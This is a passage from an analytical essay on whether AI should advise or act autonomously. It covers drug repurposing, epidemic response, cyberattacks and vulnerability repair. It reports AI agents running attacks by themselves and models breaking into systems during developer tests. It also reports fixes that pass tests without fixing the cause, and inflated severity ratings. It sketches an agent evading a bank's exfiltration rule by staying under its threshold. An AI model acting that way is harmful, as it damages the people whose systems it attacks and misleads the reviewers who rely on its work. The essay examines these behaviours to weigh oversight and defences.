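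The search took 48 hours, and the team published its recommendation in February. The software was strictly non-agentic, since it only answered queries. The scientists chose every query, recognised what the endocytosis group might mean and picked the drug. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review, describes the AI's role as speeding up hypothesis generation, which seems right.

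### What the trials found

The first large randomised trial of baricitinib, ACTT-2, enrolled patients between May and July 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the drug for emergency use in November, about nine months after BenevolentAI's recommendation. The 48-hour search therefore took less than 1 per cent of the time from the start of the search to the authorisation.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result |
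|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Baricitinib plus the antiviral remdesivir, against remdesivir alone | Typical recovery in 7 days instead of 8 |
| ACTT-4 | 1,010 | Baricitinib against the steroid dexamethasone, both with remdesivir | No difference in survival without a ventilator |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Baricitinib against placebo, both with standard care | No clear difference in how many patients got worse, but 38 per cent fewer deaths within 28 days |
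| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Baricitinib plus usual care, against usual care alone | 13 per cent fewer deaths within 28 days |

Recovering one day sooner is a modest benefit, but the sickest patients in ACTT-2 gained more. According to *SARS-CoV-2 and Coronavirus Disease Mitigation*, a review of treatments, patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask typically recovered in 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without. Among the 223 patients also taking steroids, however, there was no difference. Smith and colleagues also report a 35 per cent reduction in deaths in ACTT-2, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

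The result of COV-BARRIER is harder to interpret. Eli Lilly, which makes baricitinib, sponsored the trial. Its main outcome was whether patients got worse, meaning they needed more help with breathing or died. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults*, a report on a later trial, notes that COV-BARRIER did not show a difference on this measure. Yet 62 of 764 patients in the baricitinib group died within 28 days, compared with 100 of 761 in the placebo group. *A Clinical Insight on New Discovered Molecules and Repurposed Drugs* reports this as one death averted for every 20 patients treated.

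Researchers name a main outcome in advance because a trial that measures many things will often find a striking difference in one of them by luck. This trial missed its main outcome, so the large fall in deaths it found needed confirmation. The same caution applies to the results for its critically ill patients, who numbered only about a hundred. *HIV and COVID-19 Co-Infection* reports that 39 per cent of those on baricitinib died, compared with 58 per cent of those on placebo.

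RECOVERY, a British trial more than five times the size of COV-BARRIER, confirmed the finding. Its main outcome was death within 28 days, which baricitinib reduced by 13 per cent, according to the review *Antivirals in COVID-19*. In absolute terms, about 12 per cent of patients died with baricitinib and 14 per cent without it. The effect was smaller than in COV-BARRIER partly because patients received better care, with nearly all of them already taking a steroid. The trial's organisers began testing baricitinib in February 2021, a year after BenevolentAI's recommendation, and published the full results in July 2022 as *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022).

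Baricitinib has saved lives, but it is less clear how much the AI contributed. The drug was already well known to reduce inflammation. BenevolentAI's distinctive prediction was that it would also keep the virus out of cells. Laboratory experiments supported this, but the trials measured recovery and death, and the effect on inflammation could account for both. Doctors could think of calming the immune system without a knowledge graph. In February 2020, doctors in Wuhan began a small trial of ruxolitinib, a drug of the same class. Without the AI, somebody would probably still have tried baricitinib, though perhaps months later.

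It is also one success among many suggestions. Smith and colleagues mention another team whose knowledge graph produced a list of 41 approved drugs. The list included steroids, which turned out to help, and hydroxychloroquine, which generally did not. As far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had tested the rest in randomised trials against Covid-19. With a list that long, the people running trials have to choose which drugs to test on their patients.

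### Why the chest-image models failed

Many more researchers worked on diagnosis than on knowledge graphs. During 2020, they published hundreds of machine-learning models meant to recognise Covid-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, or predict how ill a patient would become. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021). In the preprint, they started with 2,212 papers, kept 319 after screening the full texts and found 61 of those documented well enough to assess in detail. They judged that none of the 61 described a model of potential clinical use.

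Reported accuracy for the better X-ray networks ranged from 88 to 99 per cent, but much of that accuracy came from faults in the data. Some teams used X-rays of children as the healthy comparison and X-rays of adults as the Covid-19 cases. A program can score very well on such data by recognising a small ribcage, which is useless in a hospital where all the patients are adults.

Anyone could contribute to some public image collections, so researchers couldn't be sure that a patient labelled as having Covid-19 really had it. Some collections also contained copies of others. One team tested its model on a collection that included both of its training collections, though it believed the test images were independent.

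The testing was weak even where the data were sound. In 47 of the 61 papers, researchers tested their models only on images from the source that had supplied the training data. A model can do well on such a test and still fail on images from elsewhere. Most of the data sets were small, and only 13 of the papers came with code that others could check. Roberts and colleagues found a high risk of bias in 54 of the papers and could not rule it out in the other seven.

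Even a good model for reading scans would not have transformed the response, because doctors already had a laboratory test for the virus and used scans mainly to supplement it or to replace it where it was scarce. Researchers had chosen the problem partly because image classifiers were available, which is a poor guide to what an emergency needs.

These were narrow models from 2020. A general model from 2026 could probably have flagged the children's X-rays to the developers, but it could not have supplied the missing information about who was really infected. That required hospitals to collect and share reliable records early in a pandemic, when their staff had little time.

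### Predicting mutations and designing antibody fragments

EVEscape, a system from researchers at Harvard and Oxford, uses old data to estimate which mutations would help a virus evade the antibodies that people already have, so that vaccine makers can prepare for likely variants. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues described it in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (2023). It scores each mutation by combining an estimate of whether the mutated virus would still function with information about how antibodies recognise the virus.

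The researchers tested EVEscape by training it only on sequences available before 2020 and comparing its predictions with what happened in the pandemic. About half of the mutations it ranked highest in the most important part of the virus's spike protein had appeared by May 2023. Its predictions were about as accurate as those from large laboratory experiments. Those experiments need antibodies from infected or vaccinated people, so nobody can do them at the start of an outbreak, whereas EVEscape can work from data on related viruses.

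This is good evidence that a non-agentic model can anticipate something new, at least within a well-studied family of viruses. But the test was retrospective. The researchers designed the system after the pandemic had begun, and no vaccine maker had the predictions in January 2020. A company with them would still have needed to decide which variants to prepare for, then make and test the vaccine.

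The Virtual Lab is much closer to an agent. Swanson, Wu and colleagues described it in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025). A general-purpose language model played several roles, including a lead scientist, an immunologist, a computational biologist and a critic. These agents held "meetings" to discuss a problem and criticise each other's proposals.

The human researchers asked for nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the Covid-19 virus. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies rather than design new ones from scratch, chose the specialised software and wrote programs to combine its results. People wrote about 1 per cent of the words in these exchanges. The agents' procedure produced 92 designs, which people then made and tested. Two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the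 original virus.

The Virtual Lab's agents were strongly goal-directed and made many choices that a scientist would normally make. But people had set the goal, and the agents could not order experiments or treat anyone, so the system fits only the loose reading of "non-agentic". The project shows that a general model can organise narrow tools, including AlphaFold, into working research, but it does not establish that the results protect against disease, because the researchers measured binding in a laboratory, and most molecules that bind well never become medicines.

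*Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines* (Cara, 2026) reports that pEVAC-PS, an AI-designed vaccine from the University of Cambridge, passed a phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people. It appeared to be safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* describes it as the first vaccine designed entirely by AI to reach human tests. The researchers hope to use the same approach against influenza and Ebola.

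A vaccine against a whole family of viruses could protect people from a member of the family that nobody has encountered yet, and health agencies could stockpile it. That would be more useful than quickly designing a new vaccine after every outbreak. But a phase I trial doesn't measure protection against infection, and this one was slow, with results coming more than four years after the first volunteers received pEVAC-PS in late 2021.

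### The Bundibugyo outbreak and the 100-day goal

After Covid-19, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Governments and companies have since endorsed this "100 Days Mission". For Covid-19, the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine came 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Design took very little of that time. Moderna settled the design of its own vaccine in about two days.

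A 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) was a hard test of the goal. Scientists had known for years about the virus, a rarer relative of the one behind most Ebola epidemics, but there was no approved vaccine or specific treatment. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the early response from inside CEPI. The table combines that account with later announcements and measures time from the declaration of an international emergency in mid-May.

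| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −12 | The World Health Organization (WHO) receives the first reports of cases |
| 3 | CEPI activates its networks of laboratories, trial specialists and manufacturers |
| By 14 | CEPI funds three vaccine projects |
| 46 | A trial of treatments opens to patients |
| About 68 | The first volunteers receive an experimental vaccine |
| 100 | There is still no approved vaccine |
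| About 150 to 167 | An efficacy trial begins with Ervebo, a vaccine against a related Ebola virus |
| 197 | The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo enters that trial |

Parts of the 2026 response were very fast. The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days. The emergency declaration came 12 days after the first reports, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. The first volunteers received a vaccine in less than half the time it took in that epidemic, even though scientists had already started work on a vaccine before it began.

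The virus still spread faster than the response. In early July, NPR's *There's no treatment designed for the Ebola strain ravaging DRC* (2026) reported more than 1,560 people ill and over 500 dead. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reported more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths in the DRC by 30 November.

Lurie and Kelland call the 100-day goal ambitious but within reach. So far, the record better supports "ambitious" than "within reach". At day 100, the vaccines had only just entered phase I trials, and nobody knew whether they worked. CEPI also had a reason to sound hopeful, since it was asking for $128 million in emergency funding to keep the programme on schedule. But Lurie and Kelland write frankly that surveillance, case reporting and contact tracing in the DRC were too weak to support an effective vaccination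 campaign, and that without faster funding the late trials would face life-threatening delays.

Approvals took time as well. On 13 October, the efficacy trial still needed ethical and regulatory clearance, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The trial began later that month. In early November, WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced that expert groups had recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo. Almost four weeks passed before the first participant received one of them. By then, the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses, so manufacturing was ahead of the evidence, when it usually lags behind.

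AI hardly appears in this account. Lurie and Kelland attribute the speed to existing vaccine technologies, earlier investment and established partnerships. The vaccine that entered efficacy testing in November uses the same technology as the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19, so its developers did not have to invent a new kind of vaccine.

The strongest claim for AI is that it speeds up detection. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office says that "epidemic intelligence" has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Time saved at the start of an outbreak is worth more than time saved later, because there are fewer people to trace and isolate. But epidemic intelligence also includes reporting by clinics and investigation by health workers, and the figure does not separate AI's contribution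 from theirs.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reported in August that AI can bring together scattered information about outbreaks faster than people can by hand (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, 2026). It described the research as exploratory and said that human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. General-purpose models may well have saved health workers time in 2026 by translating reports or drafting trial documents, but measurements of the time saved or of any benefit to patients are hard to find.

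### Whether autonomy would have helped

In most of these cases, AI shortened a stage that was already short.

| Case | What AI shortened | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | Finding a candidate drug | Starting, running and reviewing trials |
| Chest-image models | Nothing of clinical value | Collecting reliable images and testing on new patients |
| EVEscape | The wait for antibody samples, in a retrospective test | Making and testing updated vaccines |
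| Virtual Lab | Planning and programming the designs | Tests in laboratories, animals and people |
| Cambridge vaccine | Designing one vaccine for many viruses | Trials in people |
| Bundibugyo outbreak | Possibly detection, by at most five days | Contact tracing, funding, approvals and efficacy trials |

An autonomous system might still have shortened the later stages, and the baricitinib case is the best argument for this. ACTT-2 recruited its patients in under eight weeks and followed each for about four, which accounts for roughly three of the nine months between the recommendation and the authorisation. People spent the other six months deciding to test the drug, organising the trial, analysing the data and reviewing the results. An agent that could write to hospitals, draft protocols and submit applications might have saved weeks or even months of that time.

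But people can also act quickly when they have prepared and agree on what to do. The organisers of RECOVERY enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting the protocol in March 2020. By June, their large, simple trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap and familiar steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, making it the most valuable early treatment for Covid-19. Baricitinib did not enter the same trial until February 2021, mainly because there were many candidates and no agreement on which was the most promising.

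Better predictions would have helped with that choice. If a system with a good record had given baricitinib a 60 per cent chance of reducing deaths and most rival drugs 5 per cent, the organisers would have had a strong reason to test it sooner. Producing such estimates requires intelligence but no power to act, and Scientist AI is meant to produce them. BenevolentAI's graph gave a list of drugs with measures of their potency, which is much less useful for choosing between trials.

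Giving an AI system the power to skip trials would have been dangerous. In March 2020, American regulators authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use on thin evidence, then withdrew the authorisation in June. An agent with the same evidence and control over drug supplies could have made this mistake on a larger scale. An agent that equipped every hospital with the chest-imaging model that seemed most accurate would have spread a faulty test faster than doctors could discover its flaws.

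A far more intelligent system might predict a drug's effects so well that doctors needed only a small trial, or none. That would save a great deal of time, but the saving would come from the quality of the prediction. People could act on the prediction themselves once they had good reason to trust it, which would require comparing earlier predictions with trial results.

Autonomy would have made the least difference in the DRC. An AI agent could have prepared the regulatory documents and perhaps found funders sooner, which might have brought the efficacy trial forward. It could not have traced contacts in Ituri province or persuaded frightened families to report a death. It also could not have learned whether the new vaccine works without waiting to see which volunteers fell ill.

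## When human direction is too slow

Whether people can decide and act in time depends largely on the hazard. They usually have weeks or months to choose a response to an epidemic. For other hazards, they may have years or only a fraction of a second.

### Hazards ordered by the time they allow

Asteroids that astronomers detect early are among the slowest hazards. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and by February 2025 they put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 at about 3 per cent. Further observations soon lowered that estimate to nearly zero. If astronomers had confirmed an impact instead, governments would have had almost eight years to respond. NASA had already changed a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. A committee could have spent a month checking a non-agentic system's calculations and still had time to launch a mission.

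Programs that copy themselves between computers are among the fastest hazards. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached roughly 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. That left people almost no time to react, but they had had plenty of time to prepare, because Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier and the worm could not infect computers that had it installed.

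| Time available | Example | What people can do after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Years | A detected asteroid | Study it, debate the options, build a spacecraft |
| Months or weeks | An epidemic | Run trials, make vaccines, trace contacts |
| Days or hours | A newly published software flaw | Test and install a fix, or disconnect the software |
| Minutes | A self-copying program | Pull out cables, if somebody is awake |
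| Less than a second | A spreading fault in a power grid | Nothing that they have not already set up |

Whether human direction is too slow depends on how much time is left for deciding after allowing for the physical work. With a year's warning and a remedy that takes eleven months to build, people have only a month to decide, while an hour's warning is plenty if somebody only has to throw a switch.

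### What twenty days are worth

Suppose that the response to a new disease takes 100 days: 20 for analysis, 20 for human decisions, and 60 for trials and production. A non-agentic system that did the analysis almost instantly would cut the total to about 80 days, and an agent that also made the decisions would cut it to about 60. This example assumes that neither system shortens the trials and production.

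If cases double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/*T*). Taking 80 days instead of 60 therefore means 16 times as many cases if they double every five days, but only twice as many if they double every 20. The table starts from ten cases on the first day.

| Who does what | Length of response | Cases by the end, doubling every 5 days | Cases by the end, doubling every 20 days |
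|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 days | 10.5 million | 320 |
| A non-agentic system does the analysis | 80 days | 655,000 | 160 |
| An agent also makes the decisions | 60 days | 41,000 | 80 |

Real epidemics don't grow this steadily, because people become more careful and those who recover are often immune. But a gap of 20 days can still matter a great deal when a disease spreads quickly.

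However, skipping human review is risky. It saves 20 days if the agent chose well, but if the agent made a mistake that reviewers would have noticed, the trials and production have to start again and the response takes 120 days, 40 more than with review.

Governments can also decide faster without handing the decision to an agent. If officials settle in advance who will decide and what evidence they need, and this cuts the delay from 20 days to five, the agent's advantage against the fast disease falls from sixteenfold to twofold. Governments can start production while they deliberate, as the American government did when it paid for Covid-19 vaccine doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. This wastes money if a vaccine fails, but nobody has to receive an untested one.

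### The attacks of autumn 2026

Much of cybersecurity leaves no time for days of deliberation, and attackers already use AI agents. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using software in which AI agents run hacking tools by themselves. Its developers had intended it for authorised security tests. With an open model, the software costs little to run, searches exhaustively and learns immediately from its failures. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

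None of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new. An agent can find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the owner could have removed it at any time. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although later tools may be stealthier.

The NCSC had foreseen the hazard. In a 2025 forecast, it said that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Organisations therefore had over a year's notice and correct, free advice, but many did not act on it. This counts against the middle path, which mainly produces advice, because a far more intelligent adviser would have told the same organisations to do much the same things.

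The damage so far is easy to overstate. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that in early November officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. That fits the later report, since the attacks relied on old weaknesses.

The time available is shrinking, though. By 1 December, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, even though the test contained no planted flaw. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The NCSC also expects AI-powered malware to hit British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

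### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The same abilities help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. The company reports flaws in open-source programs to their maintainers, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of what happens next. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compiles the following figures from Anthropic's dashboard as of 2 November.

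| What the dashboard counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Those that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Those that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Those for which maintainers had published a fix | 629 |
| Fixes that the ledger also marks as "fixed" | 217 |

The big drop comes at the stages that require people to act. The stages are not strictly successive, because Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them.

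VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the figure of 217 and calls the result "a staggering failure". Between its September and November counts, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Cornelißen rightly points out that 629 is the fairer number, that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without appearing in the ledger. Even by the fairer count, about seven out of eight reported flaws had no published fix, though some of those had been reported only weeks earlier.

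Checking the findings is one bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but could manually review only about 6,000. It reviewed roughly 1,000 a month, while its models were adding about 6,000 a month in the autumn, so a model better at finding flaws would lengthen the queue for review.

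Sending unchecked reports shifts the backlog to the recipients, who must then check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those 34, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

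Having an agent write and install the fixes itself may not solve the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from the first half of 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else by mistake. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or adding code that passed the tests without dealing with the cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to break something or hide a flaw than to fix it.

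The failure rate comes from hard cases, and newer models are considerably stronger, so it has probably fallen. AI-assisted repair also works well in some places. The head of the NCSC noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But Linux has many experienced developers, which a small project with one tired volunteer lacks.

Deadlines for fixing software flaws are getting shorter. A company that finds a flaw in someone else's software usually keeps it secret for a while to give the maintainer time to fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic explains that the old period was based on the assumption that people would fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find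 the same one. Now a second model may well find it. The company sends a fix with its reports where it can, and allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The systems whose failure would hurt the most people may therefore stay vulnerable the longest.

### Why defenders cannot automate as freely

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, described an imbalance between attack and defence. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of whether an exploit worked, and it can fail a thousand times with little consequence. A defender's program lacks that signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked. It also acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. Chismon warned that a bad fix or firewall rule can cause the disruption the defender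 wanted to prevent, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that agentic defence is not yet ready to rely on.

Some actions cannot wait for a person. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of a power grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. A large language model is also too slow, because it usually needs seconds to compose an answer. The fastest hazards leave no time for general reasoning by people or AI, so the defence has to be a simple mechanism designed beforehand.

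### Defences authorised in advance

Many automatic defences respond to a symptom, whatever its cause. A fuse cuts the current when it rises too high, and American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the market falls 7 per cent in a day. Because they do not depend on identifying the cause, such defences can work against dangers that their designers did not foresee.

People still direct a defence of this kind, but they do it in advance. They can take months to choose the trigger, the action, its limits and who can reverse it. A general non-agentic system could help most at this stage, by simulating thousands of attacks, looking for cases in which the rule would do harm, and suggesting a better threshold.

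Suppose a bank's software checks every minute for an unusual flow of customer records. If it detects one, it cuts the outgoing connection for 15 minutes and wakes an engineer. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 checks would produce about five false alarms a year and cut the connection for a total of about 79 minutes. Most banks would accept that. If each alarm cut the connection for a day instead, false alarms would keep the bank disconnected for more than five days a year, and the staff would soon switch the detector off.

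Chismon's post proposes judging an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies the general idea to five actions. Its judgements are rough and are not the NCSC's.

| Automatic action | If it is a mistake | Can people undo it? | Authorise it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one employee's account | One person loses an hour | Easily | Yes |
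| Cut off one office for 15 minutes | Work stops briefly | Easily | Yes |
| Isolate a substation | A district loses power | Usually, but not the harm done meanwhile | Yes, for faults that engineers have simulated |
| Install an untested fix on a hospital's servers | Patient records may become unavailable | Sometimes | Only after a test on spare machines |
| Attack the computer from which an attack seems to come | A bystander, perhaps abroad, suffers damage | No | No |

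The main weakness of such rules is that a new kind of failure can make the usual action harmful. In the Iberian blackout, for example, generators disconnected to avoid damage, which made the blackout worse. A general agent that understood the whole grid might have handled this better, if it could have reasoned quickly enough. But engineers who had foreseen the failure could have changed the settings in advance, and a non-agentic system can help engineers foresee such failures.

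Narrow automatic defences are usually the better choice for hazards that unfold in seconds. They are faster than a general agent, engineers can test them, and their mistakes stay within limits that people set. But they depend on preparation, so they offer little protection against a danger whose symptoms nobody thought to monitor.

### When the hazard is an AI agent

An automatic rule, such as a relay that trips during a voltage surge, works best against a hazard that does not react to it. It works less well against an AI agent, which looks for a way around it.

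Suppose the bank's rule cuts the connection when 50 records leave in a minute. An agent that has triggered the rule once can try again at 40 a minute, which would give it 57,600 records a day. It could also trigger the rule repeatedly to keep the bank offline. An agent that tries something new every ten minutes gets 48 attempts while the bank's staff sleep for eight hours.

Such an agent need not have a malicious owner. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models built by four American companies, including Google and OpenAI, broke into real systems during their developers' tests. They usually got in by simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

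Some defences do not depend on what the agent tries. It cannot use a password that the bank has cancelled, reach a computer that has no connection, or delete a backup that sits in a locked cupboard. People can put these defences in place slowly, before an attack, and the November report suggests that such measures would have stopped most attacks so far. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists this kind of hardening, along with better threat detection, among the ways AI can help defenders. Finding forgotten passwords and unnecessary connections takes intelligence, but a system can list them for someone else to remove.

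Once a capable agent is inside a network, an adviser that has to wait for approval will often be too slow to stop it. The defender then needs a system that can also adapt, at least until people arrive. Through its Cyber Shield project, the NCSC is building such systems to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. However, Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy.

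A sensible compromise would be a defensive agent that can take very few kinds of action. It could isolate machines, cancel passwords and restore backups inside one network, for perhaps an hour at a time, but could not send anything outside or change its own permissions. A non-agentic system could check each action and block those likely to do harm, much as Bengio and colleagues propose for dangerous experiments. The defensive agent would still be an exception to the middle path, because it would pursue a goal and act without approval, and so would not count as non-agentic even in the loose sense.

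Defenders might have to widen the exception for narrow defensive agents if hostile agents became much more capable than anything the defenders allowed themselves. A narrow agent might then fail, and the argument for generality would be at its most persuasive. But unlike a virus or an asteroid, a hostile AI agent exists only because somebody built or released it. Preventing that is also a defence, and releasing more powerful agents to fight hostile ones could add to the danger.

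### How well people judge AI advice

Enough time to decide helps only if people use it to think. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and most of it comes from older AI systems and routine tasks.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Expertise helped, but even the experts often followed bad advice on scans they were qualified to read by themselves, and nobody has that kind of expertise on a hazard that has just appeared.

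Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, the job that the middle path reserves for people.

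Once an AI is good enough, human review of routine decisions often wastes time and lowers accuracy, which is a fair argument for agents. But the experiments scored people and machines on questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell which was better. In a new emergency, nobody knows which is better. An official who judged the weather models trained without strong storms by their everyday scores would have trusted them in a strong storm, when they were least reliable.

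Poor advice can also overwhelm a reviewer without being false. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws it reported as critical or high in severity, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. If nearly everything is rated urgent, the ratings don't help a reviewer decide what to fix first. Fixes that pass the tests without removing the flaw are harder to notice, because a hurried reviewer is likely to rely on the tests.

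Organisations can make human review more than a formality. They can ask reviewers to write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's, though this takes longer. They can also mix known errors into the AI's advice to check that reviewers still notice them, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Finally, they can stop asking people to repeat calculations that the machine does better. In the earlier grid example, an engineer adds little by recomputing the probabilities, but may know that the system's list of causes is wrong.

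### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, will limit how quickly AI transforms society. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They do not think AI is overrated and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they reject the idea that superintelligence will remove every obstacle between an invention and its use.

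Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but object that the discussion usually stops there. They want to know whether drug testing can become faster, for instance through tests on computer models of the body, and how regulators would have to change.

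In the example of the 100-day response, this means shortening the 80 days that would still be needed with the non-agentic system. Cutting trials and production from 60 days to 40 would save as much time as handing all the decisions to an agent, and a society could do this while still making the decisions itself. The disease emergencies of the last few years support this view, since trials and approvals usually took far longer than the search for a remedy. So does the Glasswing ledger, where the models found flaws much faster than people could check and fix them.

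The argument fits attackers less well. A criminal can use a new model without waiting for ethics review, a maintenance window or budget approval. Slow institutions therefore delay the defence more than the attack, and the gap widens as models improve. Defenders may respond by removing people from decisions altogether. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes pressure to do this across the whole economy.

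Kapoor and colleagues propose a broad set of defences against AI's risks and call resilience the most neglected part. Resilience is valuable here because it gives people more time. If a hospital can run on paper for three days and restore its records from an offline copy in four hours, its managers can wait until the next day to decide how to respond, even to an attack that took ninety seconds.

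## Whether agents would outperform and displace non-agentic systems

Even if a society arranges enough time for humans to make decisions, it may hand those decisions to agents if agents do the same work better or more cheaply. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that this would happen in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to Karnofsky's proposal to build AI as a tool instead of an agent. Branwen thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments. He also thought they would be worth more to their owners because nobody has to approve each step.

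### Choosing what to learn from

A system trained on fixed data can learn only from what people collected, and most of that data adds little new information. Branwen gives the example of an image classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs for every photo of a cat. It will answer "dog" every time, and more photos in the same proportion will not help. A system that could request more cat photos would improve quickly.

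Choosing each test in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a toxicologist wants to find the dose at which a new chemical becomes poisonous, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing evenly spaced doses takes about 1,000 tests. If she starts in the middle and keeps testing the middle of the range that remains, she needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, an error of ε takes about 1/ε tests with the fixed plan and log₂(1/ε) with the adaptive one. Branwen cites theoretical results of this form, though the gains he mentions for real statistical experiments are closer to 50 per cent.

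He finds the same advantage at every level of a modern AI system. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on next. His clearest case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Then it played against itself, explored positions that were not in the human games, and became better than any person.

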